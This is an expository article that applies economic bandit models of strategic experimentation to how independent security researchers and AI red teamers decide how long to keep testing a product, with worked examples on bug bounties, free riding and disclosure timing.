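# How the prospect of others' testing and disclosure affects the effort of independent security researchers and red teamers

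## What independent testers do and how others' work affects them

Security researchers and AI red teamers look for flaws in systems that other people built. Many work outside the company that makes the system. They choose their own targets, cover their own costs and often earn nothing until they find something. Other people may be testing the same product at the same time, and what a researcher expects them to find and publish affects how long it is worth continuing.

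Economists call this kind of choice strategic experimentation. They model it as a game in which several people spend money or effort on trials of something uncertain and can learn from one another's trials. Their usual examples are drug trials, oil drilling and industrial research. Security testing resembles these only in some respects, so each result needs checking before it is applied to testers.

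Suppose a researcher has spent four weeks on a file-sharing product and found nothing. A client offers her ordinary security work at $2,000 a week. If she stays with the product for a fifth week, she may find a flaw worth $20,000 to her, or she may again find nothing. She also knows that at least one other person is examining the same product.

### Who tests, and on what terms

A tester is a person or group outside the developer who probes a system for flaws. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel place evaluations on a spectrum of distance from the developer, with grey areas throughout. In-house staff do first-party testing, contractors do second-party testing, and researchers who have no contract with the developer do third-party testing. Staff draw a salary, and contractors usually a fee, even when a week of testing finds nothing. In that case, the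 independent researcher in the example loses the $2,000 she could have earned elsewhere.

Red teaming can happen anywhere on that spectrum. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. NTIA, another US agency, adds in its *Glossary of Terms* that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work. According to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, people wrongly apply the term to every kind of AI testing, when it is one phase of a longer process. The models of strategic experimentation fit red teamers who decide for themselves when to stop.

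A bug bounty is a developer's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. It sometimes includes a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban testers who follow stated rules. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to Netscape in 1995. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, Microsoft awarded more than $20 million to 562 researchers in one year, up from $17 million to 344 researchers the year before. The more recent awards averaged roughly $36,000 per researcher, not counting those who searched and earned nothing.

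Most bounty programs pay only one person per flaw. Microsoft pays for the first eligible report and treats later ones as duplicates, although it may pay a differential if a duplicate contains information Microsoft lacked. It still pays the first outside reporter if its own staff already know about the flaw but have not yet fixed it. Companies judge whether two reports describe the same issue by their causes. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, guidance for the bounty platform Intigriti, Anderson advises companies to ask whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second.

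Under coordinated disclosure, a tester reports a flaw privately to the developer and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, is a standard account of the process. In the arrangement described in CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the reporter suggests a timeline and then negotiates it with the vendor. Microsoft requires confidentiality until the fix and generally recommends waiting a further 30 days before discussing the flaw publicly. Another tester may therefore have already found the flaw our researcher is looking for without her knowing.

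### What an empty week is worth as evidence

Suppose the researcher initially believes there is a 50% chance that the product is worth testing, meaning that a week of competent work would find a flaw with probability 0.2. If the product is not worth testing, no amount of work will find one. A week without a finding is then mild evidence that the product is not worth testing, because that outcome is certain if it is not and has probability 0.8 if it is.

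Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, write it for a single failed trial. If p is the probability that the target is good and λ is the chance of success per trial on a good target, the new probability is

p(1 − λ) / [p(1 − λ) + 1 − p].

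After the first empty week, this gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or 0.44. Repeating the calculation gives 0.39 after the second week, 0.34 after the third and 0.29 after the fourth.

Bad targets never yield anything under these assumptions, so a find at any point would have been conclusive, taking the probability to 1. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, study the case where bad targets also yield occasional finds, so a find is inconclusive and only raises the probability. If a bad target yielded a flaw in one week out of twenty, a find would raise the probability from 0.29 to only 0.62. This case is often more plausible for security work, because a well-built product can contain one careless mistake.

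### The two-armed bandit and the cutoff belief

With a 0.29 chance that the product is good, the fifth week's expected earnings are 0.29 × 0.2 × $20,000, or about $1,160, which is less than the $2,000 the client is offering. But a find would also show that the product is good, and each later week there would then be worth $4,000 on average.

This is a two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a person chooses repeatedly between a safe option of known value and a risky option of unknown value. *Bandit Problems*, by Bergemann and Välimäki, describes the trade-off as one between exploration and exploitation. A person facing this problem alone should test as long as her belief is above a certain level, the cutoff belief, and stop once it falls below. She has no reason to resume later, because without further tests nothing happens to change her mind.

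Renault and colleagues find the cutoff by asking when a person is indifferent between stopping now and making one last trial. Their answer is

p* = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ(1 − λ))],

where c is what she gives up by testing for a week ($2,000), g is the weekly surplus on a target known to be good ($4,000 less $2,000), and δ is the weight she puts on next week relative to this one. Take δ = 0.9, which can stand for impatience together with the risk that the developer closes the programme. The cutoff is then 0.26.

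So she should stay for the fifth week. She gives up about $840 in expected earnings for a 6 per cent chance of learning that the product is good. Learning that would bring her $18,000 in extra later income, so the chance is worth about $1,050. If she finds nothing in the fifth week either, her belief that the product is good drops to 0.25 and she should take the client's work. The answer depends heavily on how patient she is. With δ = 0.99, the cutoff is below 0.05 and she would continue for fourteen weeks before stopping.

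### How other people's work changes the choice

Now suppose there is a second tester, who holds the same belief of 0.29 and will publish every result at once. If she tests in week five and fails, both testers' beliefs drop below the cutoff and all work stops. If she takes the client's $2,000 instead, the belief stays at 0.29 and he runs the test. One more test takes place either way, so by waiting she saves the $840 and still sees the outcome. Renault and colleagues use a case like this to show that two people who both apply the lone tester's rule are not always in equilibrium.

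Free riding means testing less because others' results will be freely available. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, attribute it to information being a public good when everyone can learn from everyone's trials. But the second tester can reason the same way. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, found that free riding keeps testing below the efficient level whenever players base their actions on the current belief alone.

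The prospect of others' later work can also make a researcher test more. Suppose the fifth week turned up nothing and the belief is 0.25, so that a lone researcher would stop. If a find would bring two more testers to the product, and their write-ups would show her which components are weak, a sixth week may get her their future results as well as her own. Bolton and Harris named this the encouragement effect: a tester continues at beliefs where a lone tester would have stopped, because her testing can lead others to test later and their results will be useful to her. Both conditions are necessary, and a conclusive find can remove the second, since she would then have little left to learn from anyone.

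Competition for a single reward differs because the other person's work directly costs her money. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* points out that if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can too. Suppose she thinks there is a one in three chance that a rival will report her flaw first. A find is then worth about $13,300 on average, and the cutoff rises from 0.26 to 0.52. Her starting value of 0.50 is below the new cutoff, so she would never have begun.

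A tester can also learn from another tester's silence, depending on when he discloses his finds. Suppose the second tester has also worked on the product for four weeks and nobody has heard from him. If he publishes finds immediately, his silence means that he has found nothing in four weeks, and her belief should fall from 0.29 to 0.14. If he follows coordinated disclosure and the developer takes three months over a fix, she would hear nothing whether he had succeeded or failed, so her belief should stay at 0.29. Findings are public in the first case, where all testers see them at once, and private in the second, where only the finder sees them.

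A tester may still learn from whether another tester keeps working, even if she cannot see his results. Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010), in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation*, consider two people who work on similar problems and can observe each other's decisions but not each other's outcomes. In their model, successful people stay because success starts a permanent stream of income. A person who quits has therefore not succeeded, though one who continues may have, so quitting is bad news for the person who remains. A tester who has collected a bounty, however, may well move to another product, so an outsider who sees him leave cannot easily tell whether he succeeded or gave up.

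### Two senses of independence

An independent tester is one whom the developer does not employ or direct. Most models of strategic experimentation assume that attempts are independent in a different, statistical sense, meaning that once the quality of the target is given, the results of other attempts do not change an attempt's probability of success.

Testers who are independent of the developer don't necessarily make attempts that are independent of each other. If two freelancers run the same scanning tool with the same settings, the second run adds no information. After both fail to find a flaw, the probability that one exists should be put at 0.44, whereas two independent failures would have lowered it to 0.39. Attempts can also be independent when a tester works for the developer. A staff engineer who reads the source code and a freelancer who attacks the live service may well make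 independent attempts.

The two testers' attempts are independent given the quality of the target, but the first tester's result is still evidence about the second's prospects because both depend on the same unknown quality. Before anybody has tested the product, the second tester's chance of a find in a given week is 0.10. It rises to 0.20 if the first tester succeeds and falls to 0.09 if he fails.

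The same reasoning extends to different products if they are related targets, meaning that their unknown qualities are linked and one tester's result is evidence about another's prospects. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the relation as the probability that both targets are good minus the product of the two separate probabilities. Suppose two products rely on the same file-parsing library, and each has a 0.5 chance of being worth testing, with a 0.4 chance that both are. The measure is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and a conclusive find in one product raises the probability that the other is worth testing from 0.5 to 0.8. The measure can also be negative, for instance when a fault must lie in one of two components and an empty search of the first makes the second more suspect. For AI systems, the relation seems to be positive in most cases, since Longpre and Appel report that a flaw in one general-purpose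 system is often present in similar systems.

### From the models to testing practice

| Part of the model | Counterpart in testing | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | The client's work at $2,000 a week | The alternative is often another bounty programme, which is risky too |
| Risky option | Another week on the product | Developers fix flaws, so a good target can turn into a poor one |
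| Success | A report that the developer accepts as valid | The developer may dispute it, and one flaw need not show that there are more |
| Public result | A write-up that every tester can read at once | Finds stay confidential until a fix, and testers have little reason to publish an empty week |

A week without a find can also have value. Akgul and colleagues found that bug hunters rank rewards and learning opportunities as the most important benefits of the work. A researcher who values what she learns will keep searching even when she thinks a find is less likely than the formula requires.

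The models fit bug bounties least well in how they treat the reward. In Keller and colleagues' model, other players' actions affect a person's payoff only by changing what she believes. In their oil example, once one company strikes oil at a new site, all the companies drill there, and the first strike takes nothing from the rest. A bounty hunter who reads a rival's report learns that the product has weaknesses, which is good news, but also that one of them can no longer earn her a reward. Whether she gains on balance depends on how many flaws remain that would each earn a separate reward. If a dozen symptoms share one root cause, the first report may have taken the whole reward. Some schemes treat rewards more as the models do. According to Rao's *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?*, the platform Cantina pays only the first valid report in its bug bounties, but in its time-limited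 competitions it scores every finding the same regardless of when it arrives.

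## Models in which every result is public

The models in this section assume that all findings are public and that one tester's find doesn't reduce anyone else's reward. Few real programmes meet either condition, but free riding and the encouragement effect are easiest to see when testers aren't racing for a bounty.

### News that arrives a little at a time

In Bolton and Harris's model, the risky option pays a noisy stream of income whose average is either high or low, and nobody knows which. Every hour of testing yields a little evidence, good or bad, so the shared belief moves up and down in tiny steps. Fuzzing, in which a program feeds a product large amounts of malformed input and records the crashes, is a rough counterpart in security. Most crashes are harmless, but a product that crashes unusually often is more likely to contain a serious vulnerability.

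The belief can rise as well as fall. If it is slightly below the cutoff at which a lone tester would stop, a little more testing by one tester may raise it enough that the others resume. Bolton and Harris describe the motive for encouragement as one of timing, since testing more now brings the others' information sooner.

They proved that the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which all players behave alike, and that it involves both free riding and encouragement. Free riding is the stronger of the two. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, points out that in this equilibrium each player's effort shrinks towards zero as the group grows, at all beliefs where testing costs more than it immediately earns.

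### A find that settles the question

Keller and colleagues replaced the noise with rare, conclusive finds, which made the model simple enough to solve by hand. Each tester divides her time between safe work, which pays s a week, and testing. On a good target, finds arrive at random at a rate of λ per week of full-time testing. Each find is worth h on average, so testing a good target full time pays an average of g = λh a week. A bad target never yields anything. Future income loses value at a rate of r a week.

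Suppose a find is worth $40,000 to the researcher from the previous section, instead of $20,000. In units of the client's $2,000 a week, s = 1 and h = 20. With λ = 0.2, a good target pays g = 4. We set r = 0.1, and she begins with a belief of 0.5.

As long as nobody finds anything, the belief p falls according to

dp = −Kλp(1 − p) dt,

where K is the number of testers at work full time. The same rule is easier to follow in terms of odds. Each tester-week without a find, meaning one person's full-time work for a week, multiplies the odds that the target is bad by about 1.22. The belief therefore depends only on the total of fruitless work so far. It makes no difference who did the work or how fast.

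Whether another week is worthwhile depends on two amounts. The first is the opportunity cost, c(p) = s − gp, which is what she expects to lose this week by testing. It is zero at a belief of 25%. Above that level testing pays for itself at once, and below it she tests only for the sake of what she may learn. The second amount is the expected benefit of learning,

b(p, u) = λp[g − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)] / r,

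where u(p) is the value of her whole position at belief p, expressed as a weekly income, and u′(p) is its slope. Here λp is her chance of a find per week and g − u(p) is what a find would add to her weekly income. The term with u′(p) subtracts what she loses when a week passes without a find and her belief slips. Dividing by r converts a lasting rise in weekly income into a single sum.

When the researcher stops, the value of her position is s and its slope is zero, so the rule reduces to λp(g − s)/r = s − gp. At a belief of 10%, she has a 2% chance of a find each week. A find would raise her income by 3 a week, which is worth 30 at this discount rate, so the expected benefit is 0.6 a week. The cost is also 0.6 a week, because she gives up 1 and expects to earn 0.4. Since the benefit equals the cost at this belief, her cutoff is 10%.

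Now let N testers act as a team that maximises their average income. One person's find informs all of them, so the benefit of each test counts N times while its cost counts once. Solving for the cutoff gives

p*_N = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs], with μ = r/λ.

A lone tester gives up when the probability that the target is good falls to the 10% already found, and a team of five gives up when it falls to about 2.9%. Starting from even odds, this takes about 11 fruitless tester-weeks for the lone tester and about 17.5 for the team. If the target is in fact good, the lone tester has a 1 in 9 chance of abandoning it, and the team has a 1 in 33 chance. The team also stops sooner, after three and a half calendar weeks, because all five work at full effort until then.

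### Five testers who decide for themselves

Self-interested testers will not keep testing this long. At a belief of 2.9%, one more week of testing costs the tester 0.88 and is worth 0.88 to the five together, but only about 0.18 to her. This is why Keller and colleagues found too little testing in every Markov perfect equilibrium (an equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on the current state, here the shared belief).

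The incentive to free-ride grows with the number of people testing. If K others are testing, a tester's best response is to join them only if her position is worth more than s + K·c(p). Below that value, she is better off doing the client's paid work and reading the others' results.

In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, everyone works full time when the belief is high, nobody works when it is below 10%, and each tester works part time in between. In the example, five testers begin to cut back when the belief falls to about 23%. At 20%, each spends 22% of her time on the target. At 15%, each spends only 3%, so the five together do about a sixth of one person's work, while a lone tester would still work full time. The belief takes about 4.7 weeks to fall from 20% to 15% with five testers, but would take 1.7 weeks with one.

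All work stops at 10%, the same point at which a lone tester stops. The total fruitless effort is again 11 tester-weeks, regardless of the number of testers. Under these assumptions, opening a programme to more people gives the developer a faster start, but the chance that they will all abandon a good target stays at 1 in 9.

That conclusion assumes that all testers are alike. By the same formula, a hobbyist whose spare week is worth $1,000 has a lone cutoff of 4.5%, so she might well keep testing after the professionals have left. A programme that attracts people whose time is worth less may therefore get more testing than one that attracts more people of the same kind.

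### Taking turns

The game also has equilibria in which each person is always either testing full time or not testing at all. In the most unequal of these, the researcher and the second tester both work full time for the first 3.4 weeks, until the belief has fallen to about 20.5%. He then continues alone for roughly three working days. When the belief reaches about 18.8%, he stops and she resumes, working alone for another 3.7 weeks until it reaches 10%. In total, she works about seven weeks and he works about four.

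Keller and colleagues explain why the testers change roles. One tester must do the last stretch of work while the other watches. She is in no hurry to reach that stretch, so she eases off first. The other tester will only have to watch, so he is willing to work to make it come sooner. For a related reason, the game has no equilibrium in which each tester picks a cutoff and keeps to it.

The total is 11 tester-weeks here too. If the testers change places a finite number of times, one of them is the last to test. Nobody will test after her, so she faces the same choice as a person working alone and stops at the same belief. Dividing the work more evenly gets the group to that belief sooner and leaves it better off on average, but does not change the belief at which testing stops.

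If the testers change roles infinitely many times, nobody has a last turn. The turns get shorter and shorter, and each tester does her small share because the next person starts only once the belief has fallen far enough. If she skips her turn, the belief stays where it is and the others do nothing. The total can then come as close as one likes to the team's 17.5 tester-weeks, but the work still takes too long because only one person works at a time. The last 6.5 tester-weeks would take 6.5 calendar weeks, compared with 1.3 for five people working together.

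This last result matters little in practice. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, show that it disappears once people can change what they are doing only at set intervals, however short. When finds are conclusive and people can switch only at such intervals, nobody tests below the lone tester's cutoff in any equilibrium. Security researchers plan their work in hours and days, so they cannot switch endlessly.

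### The two conditions for encouragement

The model with conclusive finds has no encouragement effect. Keller and colleagues explain its absence by the two conditions the effect requires. One person's testing must make later testing by others more likely, and that later testing must be valuable to the first person, whom they call the pioneer.

Suppose the belief is 9% and everybody has stopped. If the researcher continues alone and finds a flaw, the others will come back, so the first condition holds. But a conclusive find also tells her that the target is good, so she will keep testing it whatever the others do. The second condition fails because nothing in their results could change her mind. She therefore has no more reason to continue at 9% than if she were the only tester.

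The second condition fails less easily in security work than this suggests. The model's only unknown is whether the target is good. A researcher who is certain that a product has many flaws still doesn't know where they are, so other people's write-ups can be useful to her even after a conclusive find.

### Finds that leave room for doubt

In Keller and Rady's model, bad targets also yield finds, but less often. In the example, finds now arrive at a rate of λ1 = 0.2 a week on a good target and λ0 = 0.02 on a bad one, and each is still worth 20. A bad target therefore produces an average of one find every fifty weeks, or finds worth 0.4 a week.

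The lone tester's cutoff has the same general form as before:

p*_1 = μ1(s − λ0h) / [(μ1 + 1)(λ1h − s) + μ1(s − λ0h)],

where μ1 is the positive solution of r + λ0 − μ(λ1 − λ0) = λ0(λ0/λ1)^μ. In the example μ1 is about 0.64 and the cutoff is about 7.2%. It is lower than the earlier 10% partly because time spent on a bad target is no longer a complete loss.

After a find, the belief jumps from p to

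j(p) = λ1p / [λ1p + λ0(1 − p)].

The probability that the target is good rises from 7.2% to about 44%, and both conditions now hold. The target is still more likely to be bad than good, so the pioneer has plenty left to learn. The others will now also want to test, and their results will help her decide how long to stay.

Keller and Rady prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium of this game shows the encouragement effect: at least one player tests at some beliefs below the lone tester's cutoff. The proof assumes the opposite, that everybody stops at 7.2%. A lone tester at that belief is indifferent between stopping and continuing. She gives up 0.34 a week by testing, and her 3.3% weekly chance of a find is worth the same amount, since a find would raise the value of her position from 1 to about 2.03. A member of a group gives up the same amount and has the same chance of a find. But after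 a find lifted the belief to 44%, she would have the others' results as well as her own, so her position would be worth more than 2.03. She would therefore gain by testing at 7.2%, which contradicts the assumption.

Five testers go only slightly below the lone tester's cutoff. In the symmetric equilibrium, a member's position after the find is worth about 2.09, only 3% more than a lone tester's, and the stopping belief falls from 7.2% to about 7.0%. If nobody finds anything, this adds about a fifth of a tester-week to the total, or one working day split among five people. The actual increase is slightly smaller, because Keller and Rady show that work slows down so much near the limit that the group never quite reaches it. A team that shared its costs and benefits would continue until the belief fell to 2.4%, which takes about six tester-weeks more than the lone tester's total. Keller and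 Rady also find that free riding and encouragement both become stronger as the group grows, so adding testers does not clearly favour one over the other.

Taking turns works better here than with conclusive finds. If the testers alternate often enough before they stop, all of them, including the last, do better than in the symmetric equilibrium. With conclusive finds and a finite number of turns, the last tester is worse off when beliefs are just above the cutoff, because she does alone a stretch of testing that everyone would share in the symmetric equilibrium.

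### Patience

The encouragement effect depends on how testers value the future. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020), players give equal weight to income at every date. They also continually receive a little free background information, like what research teams get from published articles, so they eventually learn the truth even if nobody tests. Players still free ride in this game, but the encouragement effect disappears. A player's best choice depends on how much the others are testing now, the safe income, what testing currently pays and what she could expect to earn if she knew the truth. It no longer depends on what she stands to gain from the others' later work, so the prospect of drawing them back into testing doesn't influence her.

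Complete impatience has the same result. A tester who cares only about this week's income stops as soon as testing pays less than client work, whatever others may do next month. Encouragement therefore occurs only when testers value later information but would rather have it soon. Independent researchers who pay their own costs on a programme that might close seem to fit that description reasonably well.

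### Testers who can punish idleness

The equilibria so far are Markov perfect, so nobody's behaviour depends on who did their share earlier. Hörner and colleagues drop this restriction and find that much of the free riding disappears. In their construction, the group starts in a normal state, in which everyone tests until the belief is low. If one person stops early, the group moves to a punishment state, in which everyone stops unless the belief is very high. A tester who stops early therefore loses the others' future work as well as her own result, so she has much the same reasons to continue as a team would.

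The threat must stay credible after good news, which depends on how much a find raises the belief. With the noisy news of Bolton and Harris, the belief rises only slightly at a time, so it stays in the range where each person would stop if all the others did, and the group can carry out the punishment. Hörner and colleagues show that the fully efficient outcome is then an equilibrium if people can revise their decisions often enough.

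With occasional finds, the group can test efficiently only if a find at the team's cutoff leaves the belief no higher than the lone tester's cutoff. The example does not meet this condition, because a find at 2.4% raises the belief to about 20%, where everyone would want to test even if somebody had been idle. The group can still do better than under Markov behaviour. Solving the model's equation for five testers gives a stopping belief of about 5.2%. With conclusive finds, the threat of punishing idleness has no effect, because everyone will want to test the target after a find.

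The table lists the stopping beliefs for both examples and how many tester-weeks of fruitless work it takes to reach each one, starting from even odds.

| Who tests | Conclusive finds: belief | Conclusive finds: work | Inconclusive finds: belief | Inconclusive finds: work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 10% | 11.0 | 7.2% | 14.2 |
| Five, symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium | 10% | 11.0 | 7.0% | 14.4 |
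| Five, best equilibrium with punishment | 10% | 11.0 | 5.2% | 16.2 |
| Five, acting as a team | 2.9% | 17.5 | 2.4% | 20.5 |

The pattern also holds with other numbers. Hörner and colleagues work out a case with five players and inconclusive finds, where a lone player stops at a cutoff of 0.455, players in the symmetric Markov equilibrium at 0.450, players in the best equilibrium with punishment at 0.399, and a team at 0.270.

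Punishment requires testers to see who is working and to react together. Strangers on a bounty platform can do neither. A small group of researchers who meet every week and share their notes might do both, although Hörner and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment in which subjects took turns instead.

### Exploration that opens better options

In all these models, no tester can earn more than g a week, however large the group, which limits how much other people's work can be worth to her. Li's model of innovation has no such limit.

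Li arranges possible technologies along a line. Each new one is a small step from the last, and its quality is randomly a little better or worse. At every moment a player either explores, which extends the line for everybody, or earns income from the best technology found so far. A team explores as long as the gap in quality between the best technology and the latest one is below a fixed size. A larger team tolerates a larger gap, so it keeps exploring through a longer run of poor results.

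Players who act for themselves free ride here too, but every Markov perfect equilibrium shows an encouragement effect, and no player free rides all the time. A player who had never explored would gain by starting once everyone else had given up, because a success would bring the others back and she could then use their discoveries.

Li shows that encouragement can outweigh free riding, which it does not do in the earlier models. This happens in large groups if the players are patient enough and the technologies offer what Li calls increasing returns to cooperation. Returns are decreasing if the value of full cooperation to each member stays below some limit as the team grows, as in all the bandit models above. When both conditions hold, a larger group eventually explores a wider range of technologies, and the range grows without bound, although exploration remains slower than it should be.

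The nearest equivalent in security to a technology in Li's model is a new method of attack. A researcher who publishes a way around a common defence may be able to use variants that others develop from it. To that extent, Li's result gives more reason to expect that the prospect of others' disclosure will encourage work on attack methods than that it will encourage the search for flaws in one product. But a technology in Li's model keeps its value permanently, whereas developers try to block a published method. Any number of people can also profit from the technology at once, while two people who apply the same method to the same product are likely to find the same flaws.

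### Unrelated and opposed targets

Everything so far assumes that the testers' targets are either all good or all bad. If two targets are unrelated, one tester's results don't change the other's belief about her own target, so there is neither free riding nor encouragement. In the example with conclusive finds, each tester gives up on her own target after 11 weeks without a find, whatever happens on the other.

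*Negatively Correlated Bandits* (Klein and Rady, 2010) studies the case in which one person's good news is bad news for the other. One of its examples is two drug companies, one of which believes that a virus causes a disease while the other believes that a bacterium does. In security, a researcher and a second tester might each examine one of two components, one of which must be causing a crash. If the researcher searches and finds nothing, the second tester's component becomes more likely to be the cause. If both search at the same pace and find nothing, their failures cancel out and their beliefs don't change.

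The researchers' behavior depends on how much a good target pays compared with the safe work. With r and λ as in the example, their behavior changes at g = 1.33 and g = 2.

- Below 1.33, each tester behaves exactly as she would alone, and a planner who cared about both of them would want nothing else. At some beliefs both give up.
- Between 1.33 and 2, there is a range of beliefs in which each tester wants to work if the other doesn't and to stop if the other does. The game has many equilibria.
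- Above 2, each tester works only while testing pays for itself at once.

With g = 4, the researcher therefore stops when her belief that the fault is in her own component falls to 25%, although alone she would have continued until it reached 10%. While both researchers work, his failures offset the effect of hers on her belief, so she learns nothing until one of them succeeds and has no reason to accept a loss for the sake of information. One of them still always finds the fault. Their beliefs add up to 100%, so when hers is down to 25%, his is at 75% and he continues. If he keeps failing, her component looks more promising again and she returns. Two testers with identical targets, by contrast, abandon 1 in 9 of the targets that contain a fault.

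This mechanism differs from the encouragement effect. She comes back because his failure is good news about her own component, and she would come back even if she expected to learn nothing from him afterwards.

The guarantee weakens if both components may be sound. Each failed search then also makes the testers less confident that there is a flaw to find, and both may stop for good. In the equilibria that Klein and Rady construct, they do so no more often than a planner would allow.

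They also assume that each person is tied to one target. Klein (2010), in *Strategic Learning in Teams*, lets both players choose between the two targets and finds that they behave efficiently only if the stakes are high enough. Researchers tracing a crash or an intrusion that has already happened come closest to these conditions because they know there is a cause to find, whereas someone looking for flaws in a new product doesn't know whether it has any.

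## Models in which results are private or disclosed late

Before a finder discloses a flaw, other testers usually know less than the models in the previous section assume. A researcher may hear that someone else is examining the same product without learning whether that person has found anything. Each can still draw conclusions from how long the other keeps working.

In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, a revision of the paper that supplied the lone tester's cutoff, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) analyse a game in which two players take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one (testing the target). Each sees the other's choices but not their results. One player's find does not reduce the other's income. A find proves that the target pays, so a player who has had one keeps testing permanently.

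### What a tester believes when she sees only activity

The running example keeps the previous section's costs, rewards and starting belief of 50%. The researcher now tests at the start of each week, and the second tester tests midweek. Both value next week's income at 90% of this week's, so δ = 0.9. In units of $2,000, a test costs c = 1 and a find is worth m = 20. With λ = 0.2, the average weekly surplus on a good target is g = λm − c = 3.

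If all results are public, the lone tester's formula applies and gives a cutoff of 10.6%. The belief is 11.8% after nine failures and 9.7% after ten. Renault and colleagues show that in every Nash equilibrium (a set of plans from which nobody gains by departing alone), the two testers stop after ten failures in total, though they may divide the tests between them in many ways.

A team would continue longer. It makes a decision every half week, so the weight it puts on the next decision is the square root of 0.9. The same formula then gives a cutoff of 6.6% and an efficient number of failures of 12.

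Now suppose that each tester sees only whether the other is working. After five weeks, ten tests have failed, but the researcher knows the results of only her own five. If the second tester would have kept going whatever his results, she learns nothing from his activity, and her belief is 24.7%. A sixth week then costs her only about $25 more than she expects to earn from it. If he would have stopped after failing, she can conclude from his continued work that he has found something. In either case she is at least as optimistic as if she knew about all ten failures.

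### Keeping the other tester at work

She also has reason to consider how he interprets her behaviour. Suppose that ten tests have failed and the second tester has just paused. She infers from his pause that he has found nothing, so she knows about all ten failures and her belief is 9.7%. He doesn't yet know how her latest test went. If she pauses too, he will conclude that it failed, and both will stop for good. If she tests again, he may conclude that it succeeded and run another test himself.

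Another test costs her about $1,220 more than it immediately earns. It has a 1.9% chance of a find, which would bring her $54,000 in later surplus, so the test is worth about $1,050 to her as information. A lone tester would therefore stop. But the second tester's extra test has a 1.6% chance of succeeding where hers fails. She would learn of his success a week later, when she saw him continue, and the delay reduces its value to her to $48,600. His test is therefore worth about $750 to her, which, added to the $1,050 from her own, is enough to make her continue.

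Her belief at the point of indifference solves

(1 − δ)(pλm − c) + δpλ[1 + δ(1 − λ)]g = 0.

The first term is this week's expected gain or loss. The second is the expected later surplus from her own test and from the one that it induces him to do. Solving for p gives what Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cutoff:

p̂ = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ + λδ(1 + δ − λδ))].

In the example, the cutoff is 0.1 / 1.3288, or 7.5%. After eleven known failures, the belief is 7.9%, just above the cutoff, and after twelve it is 6.4%.

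This differs from the encouragement effect of Bolton and Harris, which disappears when finds are public and conclusive. When results are private, a researcher who has found nothing can get another to resume work while she is still uncertain and would benefit from his work. In equilibrium he allows for the possibility that she is bluffing, and she takes this into account.

### How many tests the two testers do

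Some of Renault and colleagues' results hold in every Nash equilibrium, while others require what the paper calls a reasonable sequential equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, players must respond sensibly even to moves that nobody expected. A reasonable one also requires that if a tester pauses, the other tester concludes that all her earlier tests failed, and that if she then resumes, he learns nothing from her return. An equilibrium is pure if nobody chooses at random.

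| Result when outcomes are private | Equilibria covered | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| On a bad target, the number of tests is finite and at least as high as with public results | Every Nash equilibrium | At least 10 |
| A tester who has found nothing, and does not know of a find, never tests below the encouragement cutoff | Every reasonable sequential equilibrium | No such tests below 7.5% |
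| On a bad target, the number of tests is at least the efficient number minus two and at most twice the efficient number | Pure reasonable sequential equilibria | 10 to 24 |

The second-to-last result assumes that the starting belief is above the lone tester's cutoff, while the last holds without that assumption. The first result rules out two testers encouraging each other forever. If both were certain to continue whatever happened, neither could learn anything from the other's persistence. Each would then learn only from her own failures, and after enough of them she would stop.

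For the example, the argument behind the last row gives a narrower range of 12 to 24 tests in all. If the testers stopped after fewer than 12 failures between them, the last one to test would still have a belief above 7.5%, and she would gain by testing once more and letting the other think she had succeeded. Twelve failures of her own take a tester below the encouragement cutoff even if she knows nothing about the other's results, so neither does more than 12 tests.

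The upper figure is a limit, and with these numbers the obvious way of reaching it is not an equilibrium. Suppose each tester planned to do 12 tests. Before his twelfth, the second tester would have a belief of 7.9%, and he would know that the researcher was about to reveal her results by continuing or stopping. His own test would be useful only if all 12 of hers had failed. Renault and colleagues calculate the belief that he would need, after n undisclosed tests by the other player, as

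p*_n = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ + δλ(1 − λ)^n)].

For n = 12 this is 22.9%, so he would rather wait. The paper does show that for other values the total can come arbitrarily close to twice the efficient number.

A pure reasonable equilibrium may also fail to exist. In the example, there is none for starting beliefs between about 9% and 12%, and the theorems do not establish whether there is one at 50%. If the other testers expect a tester to stop after a failed test, they take continuing as proof of a find, so she is tempted to bluff by continuing. But if they expect her to continue, they learn nothing when she does, and she would rather stop. The testers then have to randomise. In one such equilibrium, there are one, two or three failed tests, whereas public results would produce one and the efficient number is two. Private results can therefore still lead to fewer failed tests than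 is efficient.

### When private results cause too much testing

More testing can reduce the testers' expected gain. Starting from a belief of 50%, the pair's combined expected gain is about $47,200 if they stop after 12 failures, $46,800 if they stop after 10, and $44,400 if they continue to the upper limit of 24. Compared with stopping at 12, continuing to 24 costs them about $2,800, and stopping at 10 costs about $420. If pauses are ignored, they do better with private results than with public ones only if they stop after a total of 15 failures or fewer.

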